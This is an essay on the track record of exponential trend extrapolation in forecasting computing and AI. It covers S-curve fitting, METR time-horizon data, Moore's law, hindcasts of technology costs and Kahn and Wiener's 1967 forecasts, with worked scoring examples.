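# The forecasting record of exponential trend extrapolation in computing and AI, compared with its critics

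## What an exponential forecast claims and how it can be scored

A forecaster who uses exponential trend extrapolation assumes that a quantity that has grown by about the same percentage every year, such as the number of calculations a thousand dollars will buy, will keep growing at that rate. The forecaster then calculates the year in which the quantity will reach a chosen level. In computing and artificial intelligence (AI), this is usually the level at which the forecaster expects a machine to match people at some task. Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 and 2019 are a well-known example. Critics reply that growth slows or that the quantity being measured is not intelligence.

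Suppose two people disagreed in 1999 about whether a computer would take dictation as accurately as a trained typist by 2019. One said it would, because computing power doubles at a known rate and there would be enough of it by then. The other said it would not. If the machines passed a test in 2019, that alone would not show that the extrapolator forecast better. Computing power may have grown far less than expected, with a better method making up the difference. Or the extrapolator may have put the chance at 55 percent and the critic at 45, in which case they hardly disagreed. Comparing their forecasts requires knowing which quantity each had in mind, how they thought it affected the task, how sure they were, and how well someone with no theory would have done.

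### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity that doubles every T years has the value x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T) after t years, where x₀ is its starting value and T is called the doubling time. Taking base-2 logarithms gives log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/T, a straight line with slope 1/T. Anyone can therefore use a ruler to extend an exponential trend plotted on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor.

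A small error in the doubling time becomes a large error in a long-range forecast. Over 20 years, a doubling time of 18 months gives 13.3 doublings, or about 10,000-fold growth, while a doubling time of 24 months gives ten doublings, or about 1,000-fold growth.

Errors affect a forecast date less than they affect a forecast level. If the dictation machine needs 1,000 times the computing power of 1999, it arrives after 15 years on the faster trend and after 20 on the slower one. If the task turns out to need ten times as much computing power as the forecaster thought, an 18-month doubling time makes up the shortfall in five years. Much of the method's appeal is that a forecaster can know very little about what a task requires and still miss the date by only a few years, as long as the growth continues.

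### Why early data do not show the bend

An S-curve, or logistic curve, looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Its equation is dy/dt = k · y · (1 − y/L), where k is the early growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is a small fraction of L, the term in brackets is close to 1, so growth is nearly exponential. Growth is fastest at the midpoint, where y is half of L, and then slows.

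Suppose three quantities start at 1 and at first double every year. One has no ceiling, and the other two have ceilings of 10,000 and 1,000.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling 10,000 | Ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

The highest and lowest values differ by about 3 percent in year five, which a modest measurement error would hide, and by a factor of 34 in year fifteen. The quantity with the ceiling of 1,000 passes its midpoint around year ten, and an observer with noisy data would have had little evidence of the ceiling until a year or two before that.

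In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain that early data from an S-curve determine the growth rate well but contain almost no information about the ceiling or the date of the midpoint. They also construct S-curves that start to slow only at half the ceiling, so even unlimited perfect measurements from below that point would leave the ceiling unknown. Early data from an ordinary logistic curve do constrain the ceiling, but only weakly. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) describes the range of ceilings compatible with early and middle data as extremely wide. According to the survey *Forecasting* (2020), some practitioners don't trust any estimate of the ceiling made before the midpoint.

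A critic who predicts that a curve will soon bend is in no better position than the extrapolator, unless something outside the data supports the critic's choice of ceiling. The critic's position may be slightly worse, because S-curves fitted too early tend to put the ceiling too low. Sandberg and colleagues find that such fits place the midpoint close to the day of the forecast and the ceiling at roughly twice the current level. M. King Hubbert forecast in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and by their account forecasters have kept predicting an imminent peak ever since while production rose. A logistic forecast published in July 2020 put the eventual total of COVID-19 infections worldwide at 14.12 million, but a little over a year later the count was at least ten times that. Sandberg and colleagues' rule of thumb is to treat an early estimate of the ceiling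 as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth starts to slow very early on.

The same problem has turned up in AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a system completes in half its attempts. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's series and put the midpoint at 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. An early fit would be expected to put it about there whether or not a bend was coming. An online reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes to METR's newer data, and all four matched the past about equally well. The exponential reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average and an accelerating curve in November 2027, while the curve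 with a ceiling almost never reached it. A commenter from METR objected that the results going back to 2019 would favour something close to a plain exponential. The analyst then refitted the curves to the whole series, and the differences in fit were still small.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the fit by Ge and colleagues first among S-curves drawn too soon, ahead of United Nations projections that repeatedly showed birth rates levelling off while they were still falling. This seems a fair criticism of the curve but a little harsh on the paper, which says that the data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or an S-curve and offers the S-curve as a plausible alternative.

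Knowledge of the process could decide the matter. In the essay's example, the airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, each of which improved, reached its limit and gave way to the next, until nobody had enough reason to pay for another. Ge and colleagues model a similar idea by multiplying k S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints, one for each technology. They prove that the product grows exponentially at first, then at a rate that falls with each midpoint it passes, and goes flat after the last. On this view, an exponential trend lasts as long as new technologies keep arriving, and a forecaster cannot tell from a fit to the old ones whether another is coming.

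Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law for someone with no theory of the process. The law says that a thing will on average last about as long again as it has lasted already. In the essay's version, a trend that is n years old has a chance of n/(n + m) of lasting m more. Dating the current run of AI progress from 2019 makes it seven years old and gives a 22 percent chance that it ends within two years. The figure depends on the starting date, which the essay calls somewhat arbitrary, and on the assumption that the observer is seeing the trend at a random moment in its life. Sandberg and colleagues allow this sort of reasoning about when a curve will bend, but only with caution.

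### Exponential growth bias

People tend to underestimate exponential growth when they extrapolate by eye. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave subjects the start of a series that multiplied by about 2.7 every year and asked for the tenth value. Continuing the series gives about 22,000, but nine subjects in ten answered with less than half of that. They answered as if they were applying a constant growth rate that was much too low, something like 15 percent a step for a series that doubles at every step. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, found that longer series did not help.

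Psychologists call this exponential growth bias, and they have also found it outside the laboratory. In March 2020, participants in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* estimated case numbers for the previous five days and understated the growth by 45.7 percent on average. Researchers have found the bias even among people with an advanced education in mathematics. The scale of a chart makes more difference than training. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) found that participants who saw the data on a linear scale forecast far too little growth, while those who saw it on a logarithmic scale were close to the correct values.

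Extrapolators cite this bias against their critics, but it can only explain why people underestimated a series that did continue. It is not evidence that another series will continue. *Empiricists vs extrapolators*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, calls repeated underestimates of AI progress "exponential blindness" and offers the paper by Ge and colleagues as an amusing case. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve with software rather than guessing from a chart, so the diagnosis does not apply to their paper. The essay also misreads the experiments, in which the right answer was already fixed. A low answer in the laboratory is wrong because the experimenter generated the series from a formula that continues, and a low guess about last week's infections is wrong because the cases have already been counted. No such formula or count exists for computing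 power in 2040. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) adds that most or all real processes of this kind have some limit, so a logistic model may suit them better over the long run.

### Three claims in one forecast

The dispute about dictation would not be settled even if the trend held, because the forecast contains three claims. The first is that the proxy, the measured quantity that stands in for the ability, will keep growing at its past rate. The second is that the ability will arrive once the proxy is high enough. The third, which forecasters often add, is that the ability will change how people live, in this case that offices will stop employing typists.

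Each claim can fail while the others hold. If a forecaster gives the first claim an 80 percent chance of being true, the second 80 percent if the first is true, and the third 80 percent if the first two are, the chance that all three are true is about 51 percent. The forecaster should therefore be close to undecided about the conclusion, despite being fairly confident at each step.

Critics differ in the same way. In 1999, one critic might have said that chips would soon reach a physical limit, another that computers would get much faster but still mishear people, and a third that the machines would work well but offices would keep paying typists. If chips were fast and the machines accurate by 2019, but offices were still full of typists, the first two critics would have been wrong and the third right. Counting all three together as "the sceptics" would hide this difference.

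The link between proxy and ability can be hard to score. If computing power stalls and the machine never arrives, we don't learn whether enough computing power would have produced it. If the machine arrives early, on a fraction of the expected computing power, the extrapolator was right that it would arrive by the forecast date, but partly for the wrong reason. Each claim therefore has to be scored separately, and some can't be scored because events never tested them.

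### Scoring quantities and events

The natural measure of error for a growing quantity is a ratio. A forecast of 500 for something that turns out to be 1,000 is off by a factor of two, and so is a forecast of 5 for something that turns out to be 10. Under ordinary squared error, the first miss counts 10,000 times as much as the second, so the largest and most recent values dominate the result. Ge and colleagues report a squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, but they fitted their curve to the raw values, while METR fitted its line to logarithms, and they acknowledge that the comparison is not fair.

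A forecast's error also needs to be compared with the error of a baseline. Two simple baselines require no expertise. The no-change forecast keeps the quantity at its latest value, and the continued-trend forecast extends the past growth rate. Suppose a quantity stands at 100 and has been doubling every two years. A critic predicts that growth will slow to one doubling every four years. Ten years later, the quantity stands at 1,600.

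| Forecast | Predicted value | Off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 16 |
| Critic: doubling every four years | 566 | 2.8 |
| Continued trend: doubling every two years | 3,200 | 2 |

Growth slowed, as the critic predicted, but the extrapolator's forecast was still closer. Correctly predicting whether growth will speed up or slow down is less useful if the forecaster overstates the size of the change.

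Events need a different measure, because a machine either passes the test by 2019 or does not. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the extrapolator gave the dictation machine an 80 percent chance of passing and the critic gave it 30 percent. If it passed, the extrapolator would score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the critic (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If it failed, they would score 0.64 and 0.09. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way.

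One event proves little, since a sensible forecaster who says 80 percent will be wrong one time in five. Over many events, the score starts to help distinguish knowledge from confidence. Suppose an extrapolator gives a 90 percent probability to each of ten predictions, and seven come true. The average score is 0.25, no better than saying 50 percent every time, even though most of the predictions were correct. A more cautious forecaster who gave each prediction 60 percent would get a better score, 0.22. Long-range forecasts are hard to score partly because many of the older ones gave no probability, so a scorer can only count hits and misses.

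The baselines also apply to predictions of events. Under the no-change baseline, machines will still be unable to do whatever they cannot do now. The continued-trend baseline gives a date only after someone has specified how much of the proxy the task requires, so it tests the proxy and its link to the ability together. When deadlines are short, the no-change baseline is harder to beat than it looks. If one in ten of the predicted abilities arrives on time, someone who gives each a probability of zero scores 0.10 without knowing anything about computers, so a sceptic with the same score has not yet shown any greater knowledge.

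## Moore's law and the cost curves of other technologies

Moore's law is the forecast that the number of electronic components on a computer chip, or integrated circuit, will keep doubling at a steady rate. A chip is a piece of silicon, and most of its components are transistors, which work as tiny switches. Because Moore's law predicts the number of components and not what computers will be able to do, it tests only whether a measured quantity keeps growing as expected.

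### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

Gordon Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, asked how many components a manufacturer should put on a chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its packaging over more of them, but it also raises the risk that a flaw will ruin the whole chip. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, noticed that this number had roughly doubled every year. He expected it to keep doubling yearly for at least ten years and to reach 65,000 by 1975.

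According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through five points, from 1959 to 1964. His forecast covered a period twice as long as the data did, and the data could not have ruled out a ceiling of a few thousand components. But Moore also had a separate reason for his forecast, since the precision that manufacturers had already achieved would allow 65,000 components to fit into a quarter of a square inch.

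The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the decade instead of ten, which makes Moore's forecast too high by a factor of two. Hutcheson, in *Moore's Law*, accepts that it technically came true because of a memory chip that stored about 16,000 bits. Either way it was a good forecast, since a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of at least 500.

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) predicted that growth in the number of components per chip would slow. He broke the growth since 1959 down into its causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had fit about 32 times as many components into the same space. Together these explained a 640-fold increase, but annual doubling implied about 65,000-fold. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", meaning that designers had learned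 to waste less of the chip's surface.

Moore saw no early limit to larger chips or finer lines. He expected less from clever design, because the newest kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, had almost no wasted space left. He thought better packing could add another factor of four at most. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade, and chips to hold several million components within ten years.

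Moore knew the industry well enough to say why growth would slow and to predict the new doubling time, but he got the date wrong, so his forecast of component counts was too high. Mollick (2006) explains that charge-coupled memories failed commercially because natural background radiation disturbed them, so growth slowed almost at once instead of over five years. Starting from 65,000 components in 1975, doubling every two years gives about 2 million by 1985, while five more years of annual doubling before the slowdown gives about 12 million.

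Mollick's larger complaint is that the law looks accurate because people have revised it each time the industry changed. In an interview quoted in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, Moore attributes a third version, in which performance doubles every 18 months, to his Intel colleague Dave House, who reasoned that chips would have more transistors and that the transistors would also be faster. Over 20 years, Moore's original version predicts about 1,000 times as much growth as his revised one, and House's falls in between, so a defender who can choose among them afterwards will rarely be wrong.

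Mollick also describes Moore's law as partly self-fulfilling, since companies based their production goals on it. If so, its success is weaker evidence for extrapolating trends that nobody is deliberately trying to maintain.

### Dated forecasts of the end

Many forecasts of the end of Moore's law relied on a physical limit. Manufacturers use optical lithography, which projects a circuit's pattern onto silicon with light, and finer patterns generally require shorter wavelengths. *More on Moore* (2005) quotes one version of the problem, that lines narrower than 0.2 micrometres require radiation that almost everything absorbs. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) traces predictions of the end of optical lithography back to 1977, and the industry was still using it in 2014.

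Critics have also been wrong when they extrapolated. A chart from around 2004, reprinted by Semiconductor Engineering, showed the share of working chips falling with each new generation of manufacturing. Five generations later, that share was good. Manufacturers had reduced defects in each layer and added layers more slowly than some of the forecasts assumed.

Moore was no better at predicting when the law would end. In an interview quoted by Physics World, he said that he could never see more than a couple of generations ahead before some kind of wall, and that the walls kept receding. He did think the speed of light and the size of atoms were final limits. In 2007 he predicted that the law would last another 10 to 15 years, according to javipas's forum post *End of Moore's Law in 10-15 years?*, which adds that he had wrongly predicted its end before. The chip experts interviewed for Scientific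 American's *Moore's Law* in 2012 mostly agreed that there was an obstacle about a decade away, though the article warned that readers might laugh at that prediction in 20 years.

Robert Colwell, who directed the microsystems office at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, made a more careful forecast in 2013, the year he gave a talk called *The Chip Design Game at the End of Moore's Law*. *Moore's Law Dead by 2022, Expert Says* (Merritt, 2013) defines the law as packing twice as many transistors onto the same area every two years. It reports that Colwell chose 2020 as the earliest date for the law's end and could be talked into 2022. He expected this to happen at the 7-nanometre generation of manufacturing, or perhaps one later. Scientific American's *End of Moore's Law* explains that his reason was economic, since chipmakers would find it harder to justify the huge cost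 of developing each new generation. 3D InCites compares his forecast with one by the physicist Michio Kaku, who gave a similar date but blamed heat and leaking current.

Whether Colwell was right depends on how Moore's law is defined. ACM Queue's *Chipping Away at Moore's Law* (2020) notes that Intel, the law's best-known champion, had not shrunk its transistors since 2014, so it had fallen behind the two-year schedule before Colwell's earliest date. Other manufacturers later sold chips that they label 5 and 3 nanometres. APNIC Labs says a single chip in the mid-2020s holds about 100 billion transistors and treats this as fifty years of sustained exponential growth.

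The number of components per chip kept growing, but more slowly than Moore's law predicted. Doubling every two years from 65,000 components in 1975 would give 2.2 trillion by 2025, about 22 times the actual number. The average doubling time over the half century was about 2.4 years. Growth was slower still by Merritt's definition of the law, which counts components per unit of area, because part of the increase per chip came from chips becoming larger.

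The failed forecasts of the end of Moore's law were all based on a real limit on one technique, which forecasters mistook for a limit on the whole trend. Colwell's argument about cost did not depend on a single technique, which may be why it has held up better.

### Clock speed and cost

Clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes each second, doubled about every 18 months from the late 1980s to 2002. This was thanks to a relationship called Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. The doubling then stopped, while transistor counts in the same chips kept rising.

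The power a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to C · V² · f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. Suppose engineers halve all of a transistor's dimensions and its voltage. C halves, V² falls to a quarter, and the smaller transistor can switch twice as often, so it uses ½ × ¼ × 2 = ¼ as much power. It also takes up a quarter of the area, so the power per square millimetre stays the same, and the chip runs twice as fast without getting hotter. Moore noted in 1965 that shrinking a circuit allows higher speed for the same power per unit area.

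The calculation works only if the voltage falls along with the transistor's size. At low voltages, transistors do not switch off completely and current leaks through them, so by the mid-2000s engineers could not keep lowering the voltage at the old pace. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else scales as before, each halving of the dimensions quadruples the power per square millimetre.

Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, said in April 2002 that processors would reach 30 gigahertz by 2010. Semiconductor Engineering reports that Intel sold a 3.8-gigahertz processor in November 2004 and that ten years later standard commercial processors had still not doubled that speed. Gelsinger's forecast was therefore too high by a factor of at least about four. Fred Pollack, who directed Intel's microprocessor research, had already given a warning in 1999, when he showed a chart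 that compared the power density of processors with that of a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the surface of the sun.

The two simple baselines, continued trend and no change, give opposite verdicts on these quantities.

| Quantity and period | Past doubling time | Continued trend off by a factor of | No change off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip, 1965–1975 | 1 year | 2 | about 500 |
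| Components per chip, 1975–2025 | 2 years (Moore's revised rate) | about 22 | about 1.5 million |
| Clock speed, 2004–2014 | 18 months | at least 50 | less than 2 |

Extrapolators can cite the transistor counts and critics the clock speeds of the same chips. The middle row also shows that a critic could have beaten both baselines by predicting in 1975 that components would double every two and a half years. That forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 1.5 in 2025.

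Computation per dollar matters more to forecasts of AI than transistor counts or clock speeds. It can keep rising after clock speeds stall, because manufacturers can put several processors on one chip, although this helps only with work that can run in parallel. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) includes 38 years of data on transistors, whose cost fell by about 39 percent a year, and 37 years of data on DRAM, the standard computer memory, whose cost fell by about 36 percent a year. The paper also cites studies in which computers improved at an accelerating rate over longer periods, a pattern that Kurzweil built into his forecasts.

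### Hindcasting other technologies

Anyone who argues from a single trend can pick one that suits the argument. A fairer test applies the same forecasting rule to many technologies, using only the data available at the time of each forecast. Béla Nagy and colleagues did this in 2013 with 62 technologies. They report in their abstract, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), that technological progress is forecastable. The most accurate rule predicted cost from the amount produced, and a rule that assumed cost falls by a constant percentage each year was nearly as accurate.

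Farmer and Lafond used similar data to find out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They began with 66 technologies, including chemicals, energy sources, computer parts and household goods, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Their model is a geometric random walk with drift. If y_t is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, then

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

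where μ, the drift, is the average yearly change and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. When a technology is improving, μ is negative.

Earlier studies usually fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost and treated departures from it as temporary. In a random walk with drift, shocks are permanent, so if a shortage doubles the price this year, the forecast for next year starts from the doubled price. The forecaster estimates the drift, μ̂, as the average of the last m yearly changes in log cost, and predicts that after τ years the log cost will be y_t + μ̂τ, where y_t is the current log cost.

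This forecast can go wrong because new shocks accumulate or because the estimated drift is off. The variance of its error is

K² · (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from the new shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from uncertainty about the drift. The shocks contribute more at short horizons, the two contribute equally when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data go back (τ = m), and uncertainty about the drift contributes more after that.

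The forecaster must also estimate K from the same short series. This multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3). The factor is 2 when m is 5 but only 1.12 when m is 20. The errors then follow Student's t distribution, which makes large errors more likely than the normal distribution does.

For the test, Farmer and Lafond started from each year of each series, estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. The squared errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but they were about twice the predicted size.

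The explanation they offer is autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. They replaced the independent shock n_t with v_t + θ · v_{t−1}, so that part of last year's shock carries over into this year. The term τ + τ²/m in the expected squared error then becomes A*/(1 + θ²), where

A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) · (τ + τ²/m).

Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it matched the errors well across all 20 horizons. When they estimated θ for each technology separately and averaged the results, they got about 0.25, which was too low to explain the errors. The higher value may be making up for something the model leaves out, such as changes in the drift, and they say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified.

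In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than predicted, which gives critics some support. But few of the series are long enough to test forecasts that far ahead, so the evidence for a general slowdown is weak.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a product costs $100 today and its log cost has fallen by 0.10 a year, with yearly noise K = 0.15. The forecaster has 20 yearly changes to work from. These values are close to Farmer and Lafond's estimates for solar panels.

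The central forecast after ten years is 100 × e^(−1), or $37. With independent shocks, τ + τ²/m is 10 + 100/20 = 15, and the standard deviation of the log error is 0.15 × √15 = 0.58. For 20 yearly changes, 95 percent of the t distribution lies within 2.09 standard deviations of the centre, so the 95 percent band extends 1.22 either side of the forecast on the log scale, a factor of 3.4. With θ = 0.63, the term rises from 15 to 27, the standard deviation to 0.78 and the factor to 5.1.

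| Horizon | Central forecast | 95% band, independent shocks | 95% band, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $37 | $11 to $124 | $7 to $188 |
| 20 years | $14 | $1.90 to $99 | $0.90 to $199 |

With θ = 0.63, a price of $100 lies inside the band at both horizons, so someone who predicted that the product would get no cheaper could be right without the model being wrong. The chance that the price is above $100 is about 11 percent after ten years and 7 percent after twenty. This chance falls because the expected decline in price grows faster than the uncertainty around it.

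At this slow rate of decline, a factor of 5.1 in price corresponds to an error of about 16 years in dates. Faster trends give more accurate dates, unless their noise is proportionally large. For transistors, the same calculation with Farmer and Lafond's values of μ = −0.50 and K = 0.24 gives a wider price band, a factor of about 14 in either direction, but this corresponds to an error of only about five years.

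Transistors also improved unusually steadily, which made Moore's law an easy case for people learning to extrapolate trends. Across the 53 technologies, faster improvement went with more noise. The line Farmer and Lafond fitted to this relationship gives K = 0.40 for a technology improving as fast as transistors did, which is higher than the actual value for transistors.

### Does production drive the trend?

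Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright, who published a study of the cost of making aeroplanes in 1936, relates cost to experience rather than to time. Each time the total number of units ever produced doubles, the cost per unit falls by the same percentage, which early studies suggested was about 20 percent. If the law is correct, an exponential fall in cost will slow down when production stops growing exponentially, so critics can watch for that change in production.

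In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) compared the two rules on 51 technologies. They gave Wright's law a considerable advantage by using actual future production in its forecasts, which no real forecaster knows. Its forecasts were still only slightly better than those that assumed a constant yearly fall, and the two rules usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts. An earlier study by Stephan Alberth had found Wright's law far better, but Lafond and colleagues' result agrees with that of Nagy and colleagues.

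The reason is mostly arithmetic. Let ω be the change in log cost per unit increase in log cumulative production. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate r, log cost changes by ω · r every year, a constant drift like Farmer and Lafond's μ. Cumulative production tends to grow smoothly because one bad year hardly changes a total accumulated over decades. For solar panels, Lafond and colleagues estimate ω · r at −0.1209 and μ at −0.1213.

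These data therefore cannot show which rule describes the cause. The rules would give different forecasts if a government paid for much more production or if demand collapsed, but few of the series include either event.

### Solar power and the experts

Solar panels cost $256 per watt of capacity in 1956, before adjusting for inflation, and $0.82 in 2013. Farmer and Lafond expected the price to keep falling by about 10 percent a year. Their central forecast for 2030 was roughly $0.15 per watt in 2013 dollars, and they gave about a 5 percent chance that the price would be no lower than in 2013.

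*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a 2021 test that compared expert forecasts and trend extrapolations with the actual costs of six energy technologies. The extrapolations used versions of Moore's and Wright's laws. All the methods tended to predict slower falls in cost than occurred, so someone who had expected the trends to flatten would usually have been further off than the extrapolators. Experts have also been too optimistic. For several decades, their forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

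Extrapolators did worse at predicting how much solar power people would use. Farmer and Lafond extended the growth trend of solar energy and found that it could supply 20 percent of the world's energy consumption by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency, in which solar panels supply 16 percent of electricity in 2050. In late 2026, solar power still supplies far less than 20 percent of the world's energy, so the extrapolation will almost certainly fail. Nobody can score the agency's scenario until 2050. To their credit, Farmer and Lafond offered their extrapolation without an error estimate and warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend.

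### Which technologies get into the data

The hindcasts cover technologies that someone thought worth recording. Lafond and colleagues say their sample is probably strongly biased, because the series come from published studies of experience curves. A large share of the series are for chemicals, and many of those come from a single book published in 1972.

Farmer and Lafond's selection also used hindsight. They removed 13 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole series, among them nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster partway through one of those series would not have known to leave it out. The results hardly changed when they removed half of the remaining technologies at random, but this test doesn't correct the bias, because it draws only on the technologies they had already selected. The error bands therefore apply to technologies that have kept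 improving, and a forecaster who isn't sure a technology will do so needs wider ones.

Coal power shows that a long trend can reverse. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik found in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) that the cost of building a coal plant in the United States fell from 1902 to 1970, then rose until 1990, partly because of pollution controls. A forecaster in 1970 who extrapolated the previous 68 years of falling costs would have got even the direction wrong.

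The efficiency of the same plants followed something like an S-curve. The earliest plants turned less than 3 percent of the energy in coal into electricity. Average efficiency rose more than tenfold over 80 years and then stayed at 32 to 34 percent for the next 50. An engineer could have calculated this ceiling, because the steam cycle in current designs has a theoretical limit of about 46 percent, and losses in the boiler, turbine and other equipment leave about 70 percent of that, or roughly 32 percent. The price of coal had no long-term trend, so it set a minimum cost for electricity however cheap the plants became.

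Almost all of these series measure costs or prices and contain little information about what a product can do. The series for television sets tracks the price of a set over years in which sets improved greatly. The computer series track the prices of transistors, memory and disks. They support extrapolating the cost of computer parts for a decade or two, with wide error bands, but they don't show how much computing power a machine would need to understand speech or play chess.

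## Kahn and Wiener's 1967 forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967, two years after Moore published his forecast for chips, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a book that listed one hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Kahn was a physicist and nuclear strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, and Wiener was a sociologist on its staff. Their list covered computers, medicine, weapons and leisure, among other fields, so their record in computing can be compared with their record elsewhere. It also includes forecasts of what technology would do, not only what it would cost.

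Most of the book consists of scenarios, and Kahn and Wiener denied that they were trying to "predict" particular aspects of the future. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) argues that the list is an exception. Kahn and Wiener introduced it as a set of areas where innovation was probable within 33 years, which readers would naturally take as a prediction.

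### Albright's panel

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight people from industry and universities, with experience in a range of scientific fields, judge the hundred items independently. They used a five-point scale:

1. "Bingo": a remarkable prediction that came true.
2. "Okay": a good prediction that came true.
3. "Not Yet": it might still happen.
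4. "Oops": wrong.
5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

An item counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45 of the hundred passed.

Albright then sorted the items into nine fields. About 80 percent of the items in computers and communication were accurate, compared with about half or fewer in each of the other eight fields. The Bell Labs abstract of the same title lists those eight as infrastructure and transportation, health and humans, materials, defence, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle.

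The four best-rated items were "pervasive business use of computers", direct satellite broadcasts to homes, high-capacity communication at low cost, and a range of uses for lasers. Kahn and Wiener therefore had successes outside computing as well. The four worst-rated items were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, the use of nuclear explosives for mining and power generation, and an inexpensive ground-based defence against ballistic missiles. The list also included home computers, pocket telephones, programmed dreams, and artificial moons to light large areas at night.

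The pass mark was strict. If seven raters answered "Okay" and one answered "Not Yet", the average was 2.125 and the item failed. But a more lenient rule might not have changed the total much. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, graded the same list and found that 49 percent of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000. He thought another 25 percent had come close.

### How confident Kahn and Wiener were

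Muehlhauser accepts Albright's ratings but is less willing to draw a lesson from them. Nobody polled other experts in 1967 on the same hundred items, so it is hard to know which ones would have seemed obvious at the time. He mainly concludes that Kahn and Wiener were far too confident.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each item one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely to arrive before 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". This could mean either that they expected 90 to 95 of the items to come true, or that they thought 90 to 95 of them had a good chance, perhaps 65 to 90 percent each. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because of a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations. They called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, meaning odds from 1:5 to 5:1, or probabilities from 17 to 83 percent.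 If every item on the main list was more likely than these, each must have had a probability above 83 percent.

The Brier score measures how much this overconfidence worsened Kahn and Wiener's forecasts. The comparison here assumes that they gave every item a 90 percent probability and that an imaginary sceptic gave every item zero. If computers and communication made up about a ninth of the list, roughly 40 percent of the remaining items were accurate.

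| Items | Share accurate | Kahn and Wiener at 90% | Sceptic at 0% | Everyone at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All one hundred | 45% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Computers and communication | 80% | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Other fields | about 40% | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Across the whole list, Kahn and Wiener would have done no better than a sceptic who rejected every item, but in computing they would have done much better. They expressed the same confidence in every part of the list, so they apparently didn't know that they were better at forecasting computing, or at least didn't say so.

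### Did the trend in computing make the difference?

Albright attributes the success of the forecasts in computers and communication to rising capabilities and falling costs, trends that forecasters could already see in 1967. He adds that lower costs make further innovation cheaper and allow more people to learn and contribute, which keeps the trends going.

Moore's forecast shows that the computing trends were visible by 1967. But so were trends in other fields that did not last, such as the rising airspeed record and the falling cost of coal plants. Kahn and Wiener also expected fast-breeder nuclear reactors to be common in the 1980s and 1990s. Albright advises looking for sustained trends, but a forecaster in 1967 could only see which trends had lasted until then. The computing trend stands out partly because we know it continued.

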